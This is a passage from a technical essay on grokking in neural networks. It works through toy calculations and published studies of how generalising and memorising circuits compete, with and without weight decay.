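The following toy calculation is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let g be the strength of the generalising circuit and m the strength of the memorising one, each set by a single weight. The generalising circuit is right on every training example, and the memorising circuit is wrong on a fraction δ of them. With an exponential loss, the training loss is

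(1 − δ)e^(−(g + m)) + δe^(−(g − m)).

A larger g lowers both terms, so g grows without limit. A larger m lowers the first term but raises the second. The two effects cancel, and m stops changing, when

m = ½ ln((1 − δ)/δ).

This is about 2.3 for δ = 0.01. A single error among the 4,656 training equations in Power and colleagues' division run would limit m to about 4.2. Even a tiny accuracy advantage therefore determines which circuit eventually dominates.

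It can also undo the memorising circuit's head start. If training begins with m at 5 and g at 0, the examples that the memorising circuit gets wrong dominate the loss, so m falls and g rises until the two are equal at about t = 50, where t is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With cross-entropy and two possible answers, they become equal only at about t = 300, because no single example can produce as large a gradient.

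This is not quite grokking, because test accuracy doesn't lag behind perfect training accuracy. If the memorising circuit is wrong on all new inputs, their score is g − m, the same as for its errors on the training data, so test accuracy jumps just as training accuracy rises from 99% to 100%. Test accuracy rises later only if the memorising circuit is more confidently wrong on new inputs than on its training errors. If it is three times as confident on new inputs, the exponential model starts getting them right at about t = 5,000, which is 100 times as long as it takes to fit the training data. This difference in confidence is plausible, since training pushes against wrong answers only on the training examples.

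A confidence advantage works very differently from an accuracy advantage. If both circuits are always right and equally confident, g and m have the same gradient, so a memorising circuit that starts 5 ahead stays 5 ahead and the network never gets new inputs right. If each unit of g adds 1.1 to the score instead of 1, the generalising circuit catches up, but only at about t = 5 × 10²⁴.

Multiplicative weights help the generalising circuit only a little. If each circuit's strength is the square of a weight, stronger circuits also grow faster. With a 10% confidence advantage, the generalising circuit's strength g then grows 1.1 times as fast, in percentage terms, as the memorising circuit's strength m. While the memorising circuit leads, the ratio g/m grows in proportion to m^0.1, and m grows roughly like ln t. By t = 1,000,000, the ratio has therefore grown by a factor of only about (ln t)^0.1,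 or 1.3. Once the generalising circuit leads, the exponent is closer to 0.09.

A large confidence advantage would let the generalising circuit catch up. If the memorising circuit starts out 100 times as strong, the generalising circuit needs about 2.6 times the memorising circuit's score per unit of strength to catch up by t = 1,000,000. The earlier model of two circuits trained on exponential loss gave the generalising circuit a fourfold advantage, so it could overtake the memorising circuit within a few thousand units of time.

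A slight confidence advantage is even less likely to cause grokking in networks trained with Adam, because it changes only the relative sizes of the gradients, which Adam largely evens out. An accuracy advantage, by contrast, reverses the direction of the gradient for m once m is too large, and Adam's rescaling preserves that direction.

### Many small memorising circuits

The calculation treats memorisation as one circuit that every training example strengthens, but in Pope's argument each memorised answer has its own circuit. Let the score on training example i be g + mᵢ, and let the loss be the average over N examples. All N examples then contribute to the gradient for g, while only example i contributes to the gradient for mᵢ, making it N times smaller.

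This changes the outcome even if both kinds of circuit are always right. Suppose every mᵢ starts at 5, g starts at 0, and the memorised answers together push new inputs towards wrong answers with a strength of 5. If N is large, the mᵢ barely change, and g reaches 5 at about t = 22,000. The network therefore generalises late, without weight decay, noise or an accuracy advantage.

In this model, stronger reinforcement and greater efficiency are equivalent. Raising the score of all N examples by 5 takes N weights of size 5, with a squared norm of 25N, if each answer has its own circuit, but only one such weight, with a squared norm of 25, if they share a circuit. Pope's mechanism is therefore a special case of the drift towards large margins. It does not explain why the network memorises first, since g would also grow faster from the beginning. Memorisation comes first only if something slows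 the generalising circuit early on, for example if it has several parts that do little until all of them are in place.

Full-batch Adam would remove this advantage because it moves all the weights at about the same speed, but with minibatches some of the advantage remains. In the division run, each equation appeared in about one gradient in nine. If a weight affects only one equation, its average gradient is about a ninth of its gradient when that equation appears, and its root-mean-square gradient is about a third. Adam divides the first by the second, so this weight moves at about a third of the speed of a weight that affects every equation. Minibatches could therefore help a shared circuit even if the noise did not lead to flatter solutions. But real networks don't keep a separate weight for each answer, so the effect is probably smaller in them.

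### One reliable feature among many irrelevant ones

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a model can grok without weight decay when memorising leaves some training error. The model predicts a label y, which is 1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so it always reveals the label, but it is weak if ε is small. The other d inputs, the nuisance features, are random numbers unrelated to the label. In a finite training set, some of them match the labels by chance, and the model can use these matches to memorise.

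The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, uv, and the nuisance features z by ordinary weights w. If θ = εuv, its output is

θy + w · z.

The ideal solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The model therefore generalises well only when θ is large compared with ‖w‖, the norm of the nuisance weights.

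Training minimises squared error. With very small steps, no weight decay and equal starting values for u and v, the equations are

dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Bw

dθ/dt = 2εθ(1 − θ − a · w).

The vector a measures how well each nuisance feature matches the training labels, and the matrix B measures how the nuisance features vary together. Only the second equation contains the small factor ε, so the nuisance weights adjust much faster than θ.

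For a given θ, they settle at (1 − θ)ŵ, where ŵ is the best fit to the labels that uses only nuisance features. Let q be the mean squared error that this fit leaves on the training data. Putting the settled weights into the second equation gives

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ).

The core feature's growth is therefore logistic, starting slowly while θ is small, then speeding up, and slowing again near 1. Its time scale is proportional to 1/(εq), so the delay is longer when the core feature is weak or the nuisance fit leaves little error.

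In one of their main settings, Gning and Dohmatob used 400 training examples and 360 nuisance features. The average value of q is (n − d)/n, where n is the number of examples, so here it is 0.1. It varies by about 0.02 from one random training set to another. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the time scale 1/(2εq) is 500. If θ starts at 0.1, the formulas give this course of training once the nuisance weights have settled:

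| Time | θ | Training error (mean squared) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 51% |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 63% |
| 1,900 | 0.83 | 0.003 | 95% |
| 2,600 | 0.95 | 0.0003 | Nearly 100% |

Training accuracy is close to 100% from the start of this table. A fit that uses only the nuisance features, which is the memorising part of the model, gives training examples an average score of 0.9 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Only about one example in 740 then has the wrong sign, but the scores still miss their targets, and those misses add to the squared error. The core feature's advantage is that it helps fit the targets, which is broader than an advantage in accuracy.

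Training with cross-entropy, which has no fixed targets, would probably remove this advantage. With 400 examples, the 360 nuisance features alone can almost certainly separate the training data, as in Beck and colleagues' linear classifier when d/n is above ½. The loss could then approach zero without the core feature, leaving no fixed error q to make that feature grow.

The delay depends only logarithmically on the initial θ. Making it ten times smaller adds about 1,150 units of time, or 500 × ln 10. But if u and v both start at exactly zero, θ never grows. Varma said in the AXRP interview that real networks similarly need at least a slight gradient towards the generalising circuit at the beginning. The most plausible explanation he had heard for this gradient was that random starting weights already contain very weak versions of the circuits that training later strengthens.

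Gning and Dohmatob checked their predictions by solving the equations numerically and by running ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. Without weight decay, the model with 360 nuisance features generalised late, and the delay grew with the logarithm of the initial 1/θ, as predicted. The agreement is better than one might expect for a training set of this size, because the proof assumes a wide separation between the time scales of the nuisance directions and the core feature. Here the slowest nuisance direction settles on a time scale of about 380, not much shorter than the 500 for the core feature.

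### When memorising leaves no error

The delay grows as the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples. With 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, the average q is 0.0125, so the core feature grows one-eighth as fast as with 360. The nuisance weights also become larger, and θ has to reach about 0.94 instead of 0.83 for 95% test accuracy. The model can therefore learn most of the core feature and still generalise badly.

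When d is greater than n, the nuisance features can fit every label exactly and q is zero. Without weight decay, the model then stops changing before it has learned the core feature. For example, with 440 nuisance features, 400 examples and ε = 0.01, θ would rise from 0.1 to only about 0.12 before the training error reached zero. Test accuracy would stay near 50% however long training continued.

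This threshold is consistent with the earlier contrast between two networks trained on modular addition with squared error and no weight decay. The network with 2,048 hidden neurons could fit every training sum using random features, which corresponds to d greater than n, and it did not grok. Kumar and colleagues' network was probably too small to memorise every training sum exactly, and it generalised late. The comparison is loose because the networks also differed in their optimisers and length of training.

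Weight decay has an unusual effect in Gning and Dohmatob's model. With decay strength λ, θ settles at

1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if this is negative. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves θ at 0.9, which is enough for good test accuracy. A weight decay of 0.001 reduces θ to zero, and the model never generalises. Even weaker decay slows the growth of θ, so in this model it always delays generalisation, the opposite of its usual effect on modular arithmetic.

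The core feature is inefficient. Bringing θ to 1 when ε is 0.01 requires u² + v² = 200, while the nuisance fit has a squared norm of only about 9. Without weight decay, the generalising part of the model still comes to dominate, despite needing far larger weights, because it removes error that the nuisance features cannot. This distinguishes the accuracy explanation from circuit efficiency, which would favour the nuisance features here.

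However, the model leaves out the hardest part of grokking, which is discovering the core feature. It receives that feature as an input and only has to learn how much to rely on it. Gning and Dohmatob chose this simplification to avoid the discovery problem, and they suggest networks that learn sparse parity as a next step.

This explanation is incomplete for sparse parity. If the answer depends on three of 40 bits, there are 9,880 possible sets of three. A model that received the parity of every set as a separate input would have one core feature and 9,879 nuisance features. With 1,000 training examples, d would be far larger than n, and the nuisance features alone could fit all the training data. If a network learns sparse parity from so few examples, something else must lead it to rely on the right set.

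### Whether real memorising circuits leave errors

In *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla trained a network of 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of this version of sparse parity, using minibatches of 32, a weight decay of 0.01 and hinge loss. Training accuracy reached 100% while test accuracy was still at chance, and test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

To see which neurons mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough to reproduce them in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. The norms of these neurons began to grow rapidly just before the jump, while most of the others shrank. The rest of the network also became worse at reproducing the full network's predictions, which suggests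 that one group of neurons had replaced another.

This is good evidence of competition between circuits, but not of an accuracy advantage. Merrill and colleagues attribute the switch to the penalty on the weights, which dominates once the training loss is almost zero. They found the same pattern with a weight decay of 0.001 but did not report a run without weight decay. With hinge loss, the gradient would be zero once the network got every training example right by a sufficient margin, so without weight decay the network would stop changing, even with minibatches.

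Weight decay may itself create the small errors that favour the generalising circuit, by pulling some training scores back below the margin. Which circuit dominates then depends on how effectively each restores those scores. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, q plays a similar role, but the error there comes from a limit on what the network can memorise.

Perfect training accuracy does not prove that the memorising circuit is right on every example, because a weak generalising circuit could be correcting its mistakes. Removing the generalising circuit during the plateau and counting the remaining network's training errors would test this directly. Merrill and colleagues measured how well each group of neurons matched the full network on test data, which doesn't show whether the memorising circuit makes errors on the training data.

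Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss comes closer to such a test. It did not rise in their run without weight decay, so the network could evidently fit the training data without the generalising circuit's frequencies. Memorising therefore left little error to drive further learning, and the accuracy explanation would predict the network's failure to grok. However, this is only one run, and other explanations predict the same failure.

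Wrong labels provide another test because they favour the memorising circuit, since only a circuit that stores individual answers can fit them. Power and colleagues found that networks mostly still generalised when the training data included 1,000 examples that could have wrong labels, but mostly failed with 2,000. So a generalising circuit can dominate on new inputs even if it is less accurate on the training data. Most of their experiments used weight decay, which could have made up for its lower accuracy, so this result does not rule out the accuracy explanation for networks trained without weight decay.

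Memorising circuits may also be partly general. Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division with a weight decay of 1. Before grokking, test accuracy on division was near zero. On addition, it matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped, so the network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add. The addition result supports Pope's expectation of partly general circuits, while the division result fits Shah's picture better.

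### Competition among generalising circuits

A network can also contain several generalising circuits that compete. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied the frequencies that networks use for modular addition. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, and modulo 59 there are 29 circles. The random starting weights contain a weak version of every circle, but usually only three to five remain after training with a weight decay of 0.5.

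A circle's initial strength largely determines whether it survives. The correlation between initial strength and survival rate was 0.85 across ten sets of starting values for the number representations, with 50 runs each. When Ding and colleagues made one circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived almost every time. Circles that shrank less in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier that used both measurements, taken by step 4, predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy.

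These results fit the multiplicative version of the toy calculation, in which stronger circuits grow faster and small initial differences can last. They don't show that the surviving circles were more accurate. All the circles are equivalent up to a relabelling of the numbers, so none has an advantage on the full table, although a random training set could favour some slightly.

The circles also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could not add. With two circles, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was near zero. They also found that a set of linear equations, in which each circle's growth depends on the strengths of the others, closely reproduced how the circles changed during training. Some pairs helped each other and others competed. How much a circuit lowers the loss therefore depends on which other circuits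 are present, which is a problem for any account that assigns each circuit a fixed accuracy, including the toy calculation.

When Ding and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network did not generalise. As they increased the weight decay, fewer circles survived. They interpret weight decay as a limit on resources that forces the circles to compete.

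This result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a circle counts as dead only when its strength falls almost to zero, and without weight decay little pushes an unused circle's strength down. A few circles could still come to dominate the logits while the rest stayed at their starting strength. The runs were also too short to rule out late grokking if they lasted about 30,000 steps, like the test with one, two and three circles. But the result suggests that the training loss alone did not quickly select a few useful circles in this network.

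Circuits could compete for limited space in the network even without weight decay. In the AXRP interview, Varma suggested that circuits might differ in how many weights they need, how well they tolerate interference from other circuits, or how likely training is to find them. Ding and colleagues found that more circles survived when the network had more dimensions in which to represent each number, which fits competition for space. Those runs also used weight decay, so the effects of limited space and weight decay cannot be separated.

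A version of the ungrokking experiment could help decide whether accuracy or efficiency explains grokking without weight decay. Varma expects that a network that grokked without weight decay would also lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a small enough part of the data, provided that training selects the most efficient circuit by some measure. If the network had instead grokked because the generalising circuit was more accurate, it should keep generalising. The smaller dataset would be easier to memorise, but the generalising circuit would still get every example right, so the training loss would not favour replacing it. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, a solution with θ = 1 and w = 0 has no training error on any subset, and without weight decay it would never change. The interview mentions no such experiment, and Varma and colleagues' tests of ungrokking all used weight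 decay.
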